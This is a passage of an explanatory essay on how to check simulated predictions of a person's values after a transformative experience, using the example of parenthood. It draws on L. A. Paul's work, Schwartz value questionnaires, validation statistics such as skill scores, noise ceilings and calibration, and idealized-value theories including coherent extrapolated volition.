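# Validating simulated post-experience values against people's actual later values

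## What simulated post-experience values are and why they need checking

Simulated post-experience values are a simulation's prediction of the values a person would hold after living through some experience. Suppose Ruth, who is 32 and has no children, is wondering whether to have one. She gives a simulator her diaries, messages and answers to a questionnaire about values. The simulator builds a model of her, runs it through a birth and three years of raising a child, and then has it fill in the same questionnaire. Ruth currently ranks self-direction (thinking and deciding for oneself) highest, while the modelled Ruth ranks benevolence (care for the people close to her) highest.

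Ruth now has a prediction about herself. She cannot check it by introspection, because it concerns a person she has not yet become. People may disagree about how far even the later Ruth could settle whether it is correct.

Simulating post-experience values is a form of value extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value under conditions they have not yet been in. *Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong wiki entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, defines the term more narrowly, as an account of what human values would be under "ideal circumstances" such as full information about our own motives. Their definition is meant for machine ethics, particularly coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to guide an AI by what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Ruth's simulator adds an experience but doesn't otherwise improve her knowledge or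 thinking. A proposal can combine the two approaches by counting the lived experience as part of what a fully informed person would know.

Working systems already do parts of this. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each struggling with a real decision. Some of them talked with an AI version of themselves, thirty years older, with an aged face and a cloned voice, that had "lived through" one of the options. Those who met a future self from only one path shifted toward that path more often than a control group that imagined the future unaided. When the system added a third option of its own, more people took up a new alternative than in the control group. The researchers call their avatars simulations and "not prophecies", and don't guarantee their accuracy. Their trial measured how the conversations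 affected people's decisions, not whether the simulations matched their later lives. Unchecked simulations can therefore already influence real choices, which seems to us the plainest practical reason to check them.

*ValueSim* (2025) is closer to the questionnaire part of Ruth's case. It uses a language model to write a backstory from a person's profile and then answer value questions as that person would. It matched people's value judgments better than methods that gave the model the whole profile directly. But it models the person as the profile describes them, whereas Ruth's simulator has to model her after she has a child.

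### Why some experiences seem to need living through

Simulating Ruth is only useful if she can't work out the answer by thinking about it. The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known argument that she can't. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires and love it, and they tell you that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because they now have vampires' preferences.

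Paul's definition of a transformative experience has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out:

- The experience transforms a person *epistemically*: it teaches them what it is like, and they could not have known this without having it.
- The experience transforms a person *personally*: it changes central features of who they are, such as their core preferences and life goals.

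A transformative experience, in L. A. Paul's sense, both teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and changes the person. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit that people find either delicious or revolting, normally does only the first. Paul's standard example of both is becoming a parent, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists values and priorities among the things such experiences change. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul argues that people cannot imagine parenthood accurately beforehand because its most important part is the attachment to one's child, which depends on a particular child who does not exist yet, so picturing oneself with a baby is "an interesting exercise in imaginative fiction".

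The two conditions cause separate problems for Ruth. She does not know what parenthood is like, so she cannot say how much she would value it. Parenthood may also change what she cares about, so even with a perfect description of it, she would be judging it by values she may no longer hold as a parent.

Many philosophers think Paul overstates how little people can know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's argument that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has real evidence about parenthood. Sharadin points out that parenthood includes ordinary things, such as lack of sleep and money, that plenty of childless people know well. Kind treats the difficulty of imagining parenthood as a matter of degree, so someone with a good enough imagination could extrapolate from babysitting. Paul replies to Harman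 that a person with experience that close may already have been transformed, so a first child would not be transformative for them. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it means that whether parenthood would transform Ruth depends on Ruth, who may have no good way to find out beforehand.

Statistics about other parents are of limited help, for a reason the encyclopedia takes from Moss. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who can't rule out being in the second group doesn't know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is one half. The same problem arises in simulating Ruth, for every trait that might set her apart from the parents in the simulator's data.

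Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers almost exactly Ruth's simulator, under the name "digital twin plus parenthood", and doubts that it would help her. He thinks an accurate one is far from feasible at present, partly because the change depends on which child one has. If he is right about that, the simulator might have to give a range of answers covering many possible children. He also poses a dilemma for personalised predictions. They can draw on what parents came to value, but then they reflect the group Ruth has been sorted into rather than Ruth herself. They can instead draw on patterns in her own past, but those patterns don't cover parenthood because she has never been a parent.

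We think the dilemma is a stronger objection to calling the output Ruth's own values than to the output's accuracy. A forecast based on other people can still be accurate about her. Villiger grants accuracy for the sake of argument, then objects that Ruth would remain a stranger to her later self and that she can't learn from any prediction how much weight her future preferences deserve. Direct evidence of how accurate such forecasts are has to come from people who have had a child.

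### Three things to compare the output with

Ruth could compare the simulator's answer with her own forecast, her actual later values, or her idealized values, and these can all differ.

She forecasts that self-direction will still be her highest-ranked value three years after a birth. Comparing this forecast with the simulated values is free, and she can do it today. But a mismatch proves little, because she has not had the experience, and people make well-documented errors in predicting even their own feelings.

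Ruth's actual later values are the ones she holds three years after the birth, as far as anyone can measure them. Suppose her son spends much of his second winter in hospital. He recovers, and a year later Ruth puts security first on the questionnaire, meaning safety and stability for herself and those around her.

Ruth's idealized values are those she would hold under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. For example, the fright of that winter may still affect her answers, but she would put benevolence first if she knew how little danger remained and thought it over calmly.

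| | Ranked highest | When anyone could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's output | Benevolence | Now |
| Ruth's own forecast | Self-direction | Now |
| Ruth's actual later values | Security | Three years after the birth, if she has a child |
| Ruth's idealized values | Benevolence | Never by direct observation |

In this version of the example, the simulator disagrees with Ruth's forecast, gets her actual later values wrong and agrees with her idealized values. We stipulated that last agreement. In real life nobody could check it, and two people with different ideas of "improved conditions" might fill in the bottom row differently. Ruth's actual later values can be observed, but they also reflect whatever happened to her along the way, including a bad winter that no simulator could have foreseen.

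### Feelings, traits and values

Much of the evidence on how people change, and on how well they foresee it, concerns feelings or personality traits rather than values, so it bears only indirectly on Ruth's simulator. Three years on, Ruth might be happier or more tired (feelings), have become more organised (a trait), or rank safety above independence (a value). Any of these changes could happen without the others. For example, a miserable, exhausted parent can still put caring for her family above everything else.

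Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi write in *Personality Traits and Personal Values* that traits describe people, whereas values motivate them. A creative person regularly does creative things, while someone who values creativity thinks it important and would like to be creative, but may never do anything creative. They also distinguish values from emotions, though people feel good or bad when their values are fulfilled or violated.

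In their meta-analysis of 60 studies, the trait of openness to experience correlates at .52 with valuing self-direction, and agreeableness correlates at .61 with valuing benevolence. These are among the strongest links they found, but squaring the correlations gives a shared variance of only about 27 and 37 per cent. The more emotional a trait, the weaker its link to values. So a simulator's success in predicting how parents will feel would be weak evidence that it can predict what they will value.

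Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* that some researchers dispute this separation and regard values as surface expressions of traits, and that traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. Their own data, from 2,875 Australian adults followed for two years, favour a real difference. The values people held most important tended to be the most stable, whereas the stability of traits did not depend in this way on how strong the trait was. The choice of question therefore matters, because a simulator that has to name Ruth's top value could score well by predicting no change in the part of her value system that is least likely to move.

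### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

The most widely used model of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats values as broad goals that apply across situations, and arranges them in a circle. One action can often serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. The usual order of the ten basic values is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power.

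Two dimensions summarise the circle of values. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so the borders between values are drawn for convenience.

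The circle gives a rough way to grade mistakes. In the story above, Ruth forecast self-direction but ended up with security, which is five places away and directly opposite. The simulator's answer, benevolence, was also wrong, but it was closer, at three places from security.

Researchers often measure the values with short portraits. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-portrait version that the European Social Survey has carried since 2002. Each portrait describes someone in a sentence or two, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One security portrait begins "It is important to her to live in secure surroundings." Universalism has three portraits and every other value has two. The score for a value is the average of its ratings, reversed so that a higher number means greater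 importance. Schwartz explains that this method assumes people can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with others, even if they have no abstract idea of them. Questionnaires that list abstract values assume that people have direct access to their values and can report them accurately.

The portraits can pick up traits as well as values. Parks-Leduc and colleagues note that one sentence of a portrait often states a goal, but the other sometimes contains trait-like elements. For example, the security portrait includes the sentence "She avoids anything that might endanger her safety." A new mother who has simply become more careful might score higher on it without caring more about safety. The 21-portrait version is also imprecise. Schwartz reports that its average alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items for one value, is .57 out of a maximum of 1, compared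 with .77 for a newer version with 57 portraits.

Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating over all the items. Suppose Ruth rates benevolence at 5.0 before the birth, when her average is 4.0, and at 5.5 afterwards, when her average is 4.8. Her raw score has risen by 0.5, but her centred score has fallen from 1.0 to 0.7. Benevolence matters more to her than before but stands out less from her other values. Centring doesn't change the order of her values on a single occasion, but it does affect comparisons over time and between people. It also means that when some centred scores rise, others must fall.

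Schwartz centres ratings because people act on trade-offs between values, so relative importance is what counts, and because some people give higher ratings to everything. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the average can also carry information. Someone who rates every value low may really be less guided by values, and if parenthood made everything matter more to Ruth, centred scores would not show it. The choice can make a large difference. In the figures they cite, valuing power correlates with being agreeable at −.57 with centred scores and −.25 with raw ones.

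### Three views of the check

There are three main views on what Ruth's questionnaire, three years after the birth, could show about the simulator. The first is that her actual later values are the right test of the simulator's answer. The second is that idealized values should be judged by a different standard, so a mismatch with what Ruth actually comes to value does not refute them. The third is that her later answers can test how well the simulator predicts people, but not whether the idealization is good.

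## The view that people's actual later values are the right test

Ruth's simulator predicts what she would value three years after having a child. The simplest way to check it is to wait until three years after she has a child, ask her what she values, and compare her answer with the prediction. On the view that actual later values are the right test, this is the only check that can count against the simulator.

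The simulator predicts which values a person will hold after an experience. The argument for the view starts from the premise that someone who has had the experience either holds those values or doesn't.

The rest of the argument is that people can learn from a simulator only if it could be wrong. Suppose two companies each sell Ruth a simulation of her values after the birth of a child. One ranks benevolence first, and the other ranks tradition first because she will want to pass on what her own parents taught her. Each comes with a detailed, believable account of the years in between. Ruth can't tell which is right by asking herself, and a third simulator that learned from the same books and surveys could easily repeat the same mistakes. Her idealized values can't decide it either, since nobody can observe them. But if she has a child and puts security first, both simulations were wrong,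 however believable their accounts were.

A company might reply that she would have put benevolence first if she had thought about it calmly. In the story of her son's winter in hospital, that reply was true by stipulation. But the company could say the same about any answer she gave, and about every other customer. If that reply is always allowed, no customer's answer could show the company's prediction to be wrong.

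Ruth's answer alone would still be weak evidence. If a simulator gave benevolence a 60 per cent chance and security 15 per cent, her ending up with security does not show that it failed, and nobody could have foreseen the illness. The test therefore needs many people. Among a thousand new parents, some will have been through something similarly frightening, and a good simulator should spread its predictions widely enough to allow for this. The results give the simulator a track record, and Ruth then has to decide how far that record applies to her.

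### How to run the test

The test has to start before anyone has the experience. For parenthood it could go like this:

1. Researchers recruit, say, 1,000 adults without children who think they may have one in the next few years. Everyone fills in a values questionnaire, then fills it in again the way they expect to answer three years after a birth. A few hundred people repeat the first questionnaire two weeks later, so that the researchers can see how much answers vary when nothing much has happened.
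2. The simulator's makers run it on the information each person has supplied so far. They deposit the simulated answers and the scoring rule with someone outside the project, and from then on nobody may change either.
3. Everyone waits.
4. Three years after a birth, each new parent answers the original questions again.
5. The outsider opens the predictions and scores them. The outsider also scores some simple forecasts that anyone could have made without a simulator.

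Sealing the predictions matters because developers who can see the later answers can adjust the simulator until its predictions match. Even without adjusting anything, a team that tries twenty versions and reports the best one will probably overstate the simulator's accuracy.

The questions also have to be worded the same way on both occasions, because new wording could account for some of the measured change. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) describes an experiment in which a professor offers to give a poetry reading. People who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend saw the reading as more positive than people who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. McCoy and Ullman take this as a sign that people often construct their preferences on the spot.

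The wait should be long because the early months may be unrepresentative. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly says that, for transformative experiences in general, researchers may need to follow people over time to capture the lasting changes.

Some of the 1,000 will never have a child. Their later answers can't test a prediction about what parenthood would do to them, but they can test a prediction about three more years without children, so the makers should seal both predictions for everyone. Nobody lives through both futures, so the test can't check how much difference the child made to any one person. Comparing whole groups may not fully solve this. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that a treatment which radically changes the people who receive it creates a mismatch between the groups that the data cannot reveal, even in a randomised experiment. This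 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what parenthood causes, but a forecast of what new parents will value can be accurate even if nobody has worked out the cause.

### Forecasts the simulator has to beat

A simulator's errors can be small simply because people's values don't change much. To find out whether the simulator adds anything, the researchers need to compare it with forecasts that take almost no effort to make.

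The no-change baseline predicts that each person's later score will equal their earlier one. This simple prediction will be nearly right for most people if the value is stable. A simulator that is less accurate than the baseline would have done better by predicting no change, even if its explanation for the change is convincing.

The average change of similar people is usually a harder baseline to beat. The researchers calculate how much scores changed on average in an earlier group of new parents, then add that amount to each person's starting score. They shouldn't calculate it from the people in the test, because the baseline would then use answers that the simulator never saw. "Similar" can mean the same age, sex and country, but it should also mean a similar starting score, because of measurement error. A simulator that beats this baseline captures something about individuals that the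 chosen group averages don't.

Someone like Ruth already has her own forecast, so that is the one that matters most to her. McCoy and Ullman give a reason to expect it to be poor, which is that people predicting behaviour put too much weight on their own dispositions and too little on their surroundings. Parenthood changes those surroundings a great deal, including whom a person sees, what takes up their time and whether a baby wakes them at night. Ruth may just picture her present self with a child added. Reports from people who are already parents could give her another forecast to compare with her own.

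*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that people often face the decision to have a child more than once, and that those considering a second child have direct experience to go on. A validation study could therefore also compare first and second births. If first-time parents forecast poorly because they lack experience, people's own forecasts should do better relative to the simulator's at a second birth than at a first.

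### Scoring the predictions

Three numbers cover most of what the researchers need. The first is the mean squared error, which averages the squared gap between each predicted score and the actual one:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (predicted score − actual later score)²

Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The researchers calculate this for the simulator and again for a baseline, and combine the two into a skill score:

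skill = 1 − (simulator's MSE / baseline's MSE)

A skill of 1 means every prediction was exactly right, 0 means the simulator did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. The third number is the correlation between simulated and actual change, both measured from the person's starting score. It shows whether the people the simulator predicted would change most actually did.

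In an invented example, five people rate benevolence before and after having a child, and the simulator adds 0.2 to each person's first score.

| | Before | After | Actual change | Simulated score | Simulator's squared error | No-change squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 | 3.2 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 3.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cara | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
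| Dan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Eve | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 | 3.4 | 0.052 | 0.092 |

The simulator matches the average change exactly, and its skill against the no-change baseline is about 0.43 (1 − 0.052/0.092). But it predicts the same change for everyone, so its predictions don't distinguish Cara, who changes a lot, from Dan, who doesn't change. The correlation between simulated and actual change is undefined because the simulated changes don't vary. If an earlier group of parents had also changed by 0.2 on average, the average-change baseline would make the same five predictions, and the simulator's skill against it would be zero.

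Reporting only the correlation between predicted and actual later scores could make this simulator look much better. That correlation is about 0.95, but the no-change forecast has exactly the same one, because adding 0.2 to everyone's score doesn't affect a correlation. Nearly all of it comes from people who rated benevolence highly before the birth and still did so afterwards.

A simulator can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose another one predicts changes of 0.6, 0.0, 1.2, 0.2 and 1.0 for the same five people. These correlate perfectly with the actual changes, but they are so exaggerated that the mean squared error is 0.212 and the skill is about −1.3. Taken at face value, the predictions are far worse than assuming that nobody changes. They still contain information about who will change, which researchers could recover if they estimated from other people's data how much to shrink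 the predictions. A report should therefore give both skill and the correlation of changes.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect simulator would not get a perfect score, because questionnaires measure values with error. Someone who rates benevolence at 4.5 today might rate it at 4.2 next week even if their values haven't changed. This error is a particular problem when measuring change, because a change score contains the error from both measurements.

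Suppose the questionnaire's test-retest reliability is 0.80, meaning that answers two weeks apart correlate at 0.80. Suppose also that scores before the birth correlate at 0.65 with scores three years after it, which is the measure's stability. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the scores have a variance of 1 on both occasions, and let the errors be independent of each other and of the true values. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.65) = 0.70. Error accounts for 0.20 of the variance on each occasion, and so for 0.40 of the 0.70. The remaining 0.30 is true change. Dividing 0.30 by 0.70 gives the reliability of the change score, about 0.43. The general formula is:

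reliability of change = (reliability − stability) / (1 − stability)

More than half of the variation in measured change is therefore noise, even though the questionnaire is fairly reliable. A forecast that predicted everyone's true change exactly would correlate with their measured change at only the square root of 0.43, or about 0.65. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.70, the same formula would give 0.14 instead of 0.43, and the highest possible correlation would fall to about 0.38. The problem is worse for more stable values, because there is less true change relative to the noise.

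If a simulator's predictions correlate at 0.40 with measured change, dividing by the ceiling of 0.65 suggests a correlation of about 0.6 with true change. Evaluators should work out how much of any shortfall from 1 the questionnaire explains before they attribute it to the simulator.

The correction can also flatter a simulator. People with very high first scores often got there partly through a lucky error, so their next score tends to be closer to the average. A simulator that knows the first scores can exploit this without knowing anything about parenthood. With the figures above, and a group average that doesn't move, four forecasts would do as follows:

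| Forecast of the later score | Correlation with measured change | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first score | Undefined | 0 |
| First score, moved 35% of the way to the group average | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| First score plus the person's true change | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| The person's true later value | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The forecast in the second row contains no information about having a child, yet its correlation of 0.42 would look like a real finding in a report that omitted this baseline. The last row exceeds 0.65 because its forecast implicitly corrects the error in the first score as well as predicting the true change. So 0.65 is a ceiling only for forecasts unrelated to that error, which excludes those from a simulator given Ruth's first questionnaire. Choosing "similar people" with similar starting scores removes most of this problem, because their average change already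 includes the drift back towards the middle.

### Whether other people's outcomes can guide Ruth

If a simulator does well on all of this, Ruth knows that it has been accurate about other people. L. A. Paul objects that you can't learn your own outcome from other people's.

Paul develops the objection in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) by considering someone who ignores her own feelings about having a child and decides purely on the statistics. Paul divides parents into Lucky Parents, whose lives have more value overall than they would have had without a child, and Unlucky Parents, whose lives have less. If there were far more Lucky Parents than Unlucky ones, it might seem rational to have a child simply because one would probably be lucky. Paul thinks the surveys gave little or no evidence of this. She also objects to deciding this way at all. Her example is Sally, who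 has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one only because of the statistics. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own preferences play no part in the decision.

Ruth might hope to predict from her own characteristics which class she would join. Paul answers that there was no evidence for such predictions, though future research might supply some. In a footnote, Paul suspects that "more evidence will only go so far", because placing oneself in the right class takes a kind of self-knowledge that nobody can have before a transformative experience.

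Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) give the main reply in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from estimating how valuable it would be. They imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience almost none of them have had before. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience. Someone who has never gone in has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. Similarly, most people know that torture would be terrible even though they have never undergone it.

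Testimony about parenthood is much less uniform, so Dougherty and colleagues also consider a mixed case. If half of the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer should give each outcome a probability of one half and decide according to how much risk she likes to take. They report that Paul, in correspondence, accepted that relying on testimony can be rational in both cases, but maintained that many transformative experiences are different because people vary so widely in how they value the result. Dougherty and colleagues agree that wide variation makes testimony harder to use, but deny that the novelty of the experience contributes to the difficulty, since sparse or conflicting evidence causes the same trouble in familiar decisions.

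Bloom (2019) takes this point further in a dialogue, *Arguing with the Vampire*. He quotes Paul saying that the data on parenthood show only the average association between children and happiness for other people. His vampire answers that everything Sally knows about antibiotics also comes from other people, and that she would be mad to refuse them for that reason. The vampire thinks people should rely on others' data most when they face a transformative experience, because their own imagination is least able to help them then.

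The antibiotics comparison is a good reply to someone who dismisses group data altogether. It is a weaker reply to Paul's worry about variation, since if a drug cured half of its patients and harmed the rest, Sally would want to know which half she was in. Most of the disagreement that matters for Ruth's simulator is about whether anyone can predict which way a particular person will change, and the test can provide evidence on this. If a strong form of Paul's suspicion is right, simulators should do about as well as the average change of similar people and no better, and their simulated changes should have almost no correlation with actual changes beyond what starting scores explain. If a simulator clearly and repeatedly beats that baseline, then people's characteristics beforehand do help predict which way they will change, even if people have no special insight into themselves.

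Paul allows that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you how to value the outcomes, you could use ordinary decision theory, though she sets the idea aside as science fiction. A simulation of Ruth is an attempt at a rough version of that duplicate, so by Paul's reasoning its usefulness depends largely on how good a copy it is. Paul adds that even a perfect duplicate's description probably wouldn't teach you what having a child is like. That seems right, but Ruth's simulator only has to predict her answers to a questionnaire.

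Replying to Bloom in *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) grants that empirical research may be able to predict how people will respond to an experience, or what they will say about it afterwards. She denies that this settles what to choose, because the choice is also about what kind of person to become. In a joint chapter, *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul (2022) imagine an economist with a job offer who consults an AI. The AI looks at which jobs people relevantly similar to her have liked most and picks the highest-scoring one. They assume that its choice is highly likely to be the one she will later say made her happier. Bloom thinks that people would be comfortable using such a process as long as they made the final decision themselves. Paul doubts it, because the economist would be choosing without having imagined the two lives for herself.

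Paul assumes here that the AI is accurate, so this argument gives no reason to doubt that people's later answers are the right test of accuracy. Villiger (2024), surveying the debate, similarly observes that transformative experiences mainly make it hard to deliberate about choices, rather than to judge them by their results. Someone can accept the test, agree that a simulator has passed it, and still think that Ruth should not let it decide for her. Parents' reports may also be skewed towards gladness, which would be a problem for testimony even if everyone agreed that testimony can be a guide.

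### What calibrated probabilities add

The durian case shows that a simulator should give Ruth calibrated probabilities when it can't predict her later values with certainty. Calibrated means that outcomes given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Dougherty and colleagues point out that decision theory is meant to handle uncertainty about which of several experiences you will have. A person needs reasonable probabilities for the outcomes and some idea of how good each one would be. Checking calibration against people's actual later values gives Ruth a reason to trust the probabilities, which enthusiastic reports from parents do not.

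Probabilities can also cover changes in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Richard Pettigrew that uses data on how people's preferences shift after an experience. In its deliberately simplified example, 95 per cent of new parents would prefer to be childless again, so someone considering parenthood would assign a 95 per cent probability to having that preference later and weight it accordingly. If the true figure for people like her were 60 per cent, the procedure would go badly wrong even if its reasoning were sound. Calibration can't determine how much weight the later preferences deserve.

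A useful simulator must be well calibrated and also distinguish between people. Suppose that 60 of 100 new parents end up ranking benevolence first. A simulator that gives every parent a 60 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it only repeats the group average. A second simulator gives 50 of the parents a 90 per cent chance and the other 50 a 30 per cent chance, and 45 of the first group and 15 of the second do rank benevolence first. It is just as well calibrated and much more useful to Ruth. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the parent ranks benevolence first, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first simulator scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

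Good overall calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. In Moss's childbirth example, a simulator that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of finding the birth miraculous would be calibrated overall, but its figure would be far too high for those who decline an epidural and too low for everyone else. Researchers can catch such errors by checking calibration within each group they can identify. They can't check groups that nobody has thought of, so Moss would still deny that Ruth knows the probability applies to her. But for Dougherty and colleagues, Ruth can act on a reasonable estimate without knowing that it is the right one. People rely on such estimates in ordinary decisions about medicine and insurance.

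The more closely the researchers match a group to Ruth, the fewer people it will contain and the less precisely they can check the simulator's probabilities for it. Suppose the simulator correctly gives each of 50 similar people a 70 per cent chance of later holding a particular value. The share who do could easily fall anywhere from about 57 to 83 per cent by luck. With 500 people, the range narrows to about 66 to 74 per cent.

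## The view that idealized values should not be judged by actual ones

Ruth may want to know what she would value if she understood parenthood and could think about it clearly. A simulator could predict a thousand parents' later answers with perfect calibration without settling that question. On the second view, real parents' answers are the wrong standard for judging an answer to it, because some parents answer while tired, frightened or mistaken about their situation.

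In a LessWrong post on theories of this kind, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. A commenter adds that an accurate model of this person would predict that they will drink it. Anyone trying to help needs to know what the person would choose if they knew what was in the glass, and that choice is different from the one the model predicts.

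### What each theory improves

Most philosophers who appeal to idealized values want to explain what makes something good for a person, not to forecast anything. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls an account of this subjective if, on that account, the person's own desires make the thing good for them. Present desires are a poor guide to what is good for someone, since a person who has never wanted to taste pineapple might love it. Subjectivists therefore usually look to the desires a person would have under better conditions, though they disagree about which conditions.

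gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, takes Richard Brandt's 1979 book as the starting point of the recent debate. Brandt measured how well off people are by how far they get what their fully informed selves would desire. Only desires that survive full information and reflection count. If Ruth's wish for a child would vanish once she knew what the first three years are like, having one would not be good for her on that account.

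Full-information theories have trouble with someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts, because their fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by making the informed self an advisor. As crazy88 and the co-author quote him, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation vividly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. An advisor who knew everything about childbirth would still want the real Ruth to ask a midwife some questions. Connie Rosati, one of the main critics of these accounts, calls them ideal advisor theories.

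Lewis (1999) holds in *Dispositional theories of value* that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Sobel notes that Lewis's ideal judge needs a completely accurate imagination, though not knowledge of every fact. Ruth would have to imagine a night with a feverish two-year-old exactly as it would be, which L. A. Paul says she can't do.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had a more practical aim, which was to decide what a very powerful AI should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B. For harder questions, Yudkowsky would extrapolate what people would want if they:

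- knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond is;
- thought faster, which also covers thinking for longer or more intelligently;
- were more the people they wished they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the extrapolation reduces his hatred and finds that he would be horrified by the plan;
- had grown up farther together.

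The last condition is only partly a forecast of people's social lives. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell", partly because real people influence one another. But he also wants to capture the social influences that make people nicer, and he lets the process leave out others, such as trashy television. An extrapolated Ruth would talk to her partner, to other parents and eventually to her child, but she might not read strangers' quarrels about sleep training, even if the real Ruth would.

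The "coherent" part of the proposal concerns humankind as a whole. The AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes where these are predictable and largely agree. But crazy88 and the co-author point out that this may first require working out at least some of each individual's extrapolated wishes, so the proposal may have the same problems as the ideal advisor theories.

### Why a perfect match can be a sign of failure

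If an idealization corrects for ignorance, fatigue, pressure and bad luck, some of people's actual later answers will differ from the corrected ones, because real people are subject to all of these. A simulator whose output always matched what people came to value would not be correcting for any of them.

For scores on a values questionnaire, the argument looks like this:

actual later score = idealized score + distortion

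A simulator that reproduces every actual score also reproduces every distortion. If measurement error is unrelated to the distortions, the mean squared error of a flawless idealization against people's measured answers would be the average squared distortion plus the variance of the measurement error. A flawless forecast would do better, because its mean squared error would be only the variance of the measurement error. Nobody knows how large the average squared distortion should be.

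The difficulty is easier to see with rankings. Suppose 30 out of 100 mothers name a different top value than they would with a clear head.

| What the simulator does | Agrees with actual answers | Agrees with idealized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every actual answer | 100 | 70 |
| Corrects the 30 answers that need it | 70 | 100 |
| Changes 30 other answers and copies the rest | 70 | 40 |

Someone who sees only the actual answers can't tell the second simulator from the third. A perfect match with many people therefore counts against an idealization, but an imperfect match does not count in its favour. A match with Ruth alone would be weak evidence, since she could easily be one of the 70. The argument also depends on how common distortion is. If parents nearly always see their own values clearly, a good idealization should match almost all of them.

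Defenders of the view can add that later values are not better just because they are later. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives this as a reason not to simply ask an AI to predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years. By then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Arbital counts a change of moral belief as progress if it comes from, for example, learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Three years of parenthood would probably change Ruth in some of these ways, but also through lack of sleep.

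The same theorists give some weight to how people feel afterwards. Yudkowsky argues against simply handing Fred box A partly because Fred will predictably wish later that he had chosen box B. Sobel opens with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. Fred's regret is good evidence because he has seen inside the box and nothing else has happened to cloud his judgement. Parents also judge from experience, but they are often short of sleep, which may cloud theirs.

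### A mother short of sleep and money

Miriam has a three-year-old daughter, works early shifts, sleeps five hours a night and is two months behind with the rent. She ranked self-direction first on a values questionnaire before her daughter was born, but now ranks security first and self-direction ninth. A forecaster who predicted this change from her income and her daughter's sleep was right about her actual later values, but an idealizer could still say that her new ranking does not reflect what she would value under better conditions.

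The case is fairly good when the person is exhausted. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can weaken people's motivation to seek what is good, even when there is as much good to gain as before and they don't believe otherwise. When Miriam reads a portrait of an independent, inventive person and answers "not like me", she may be reporting that she has no energy for that. Her answer would then understate how much she values it.

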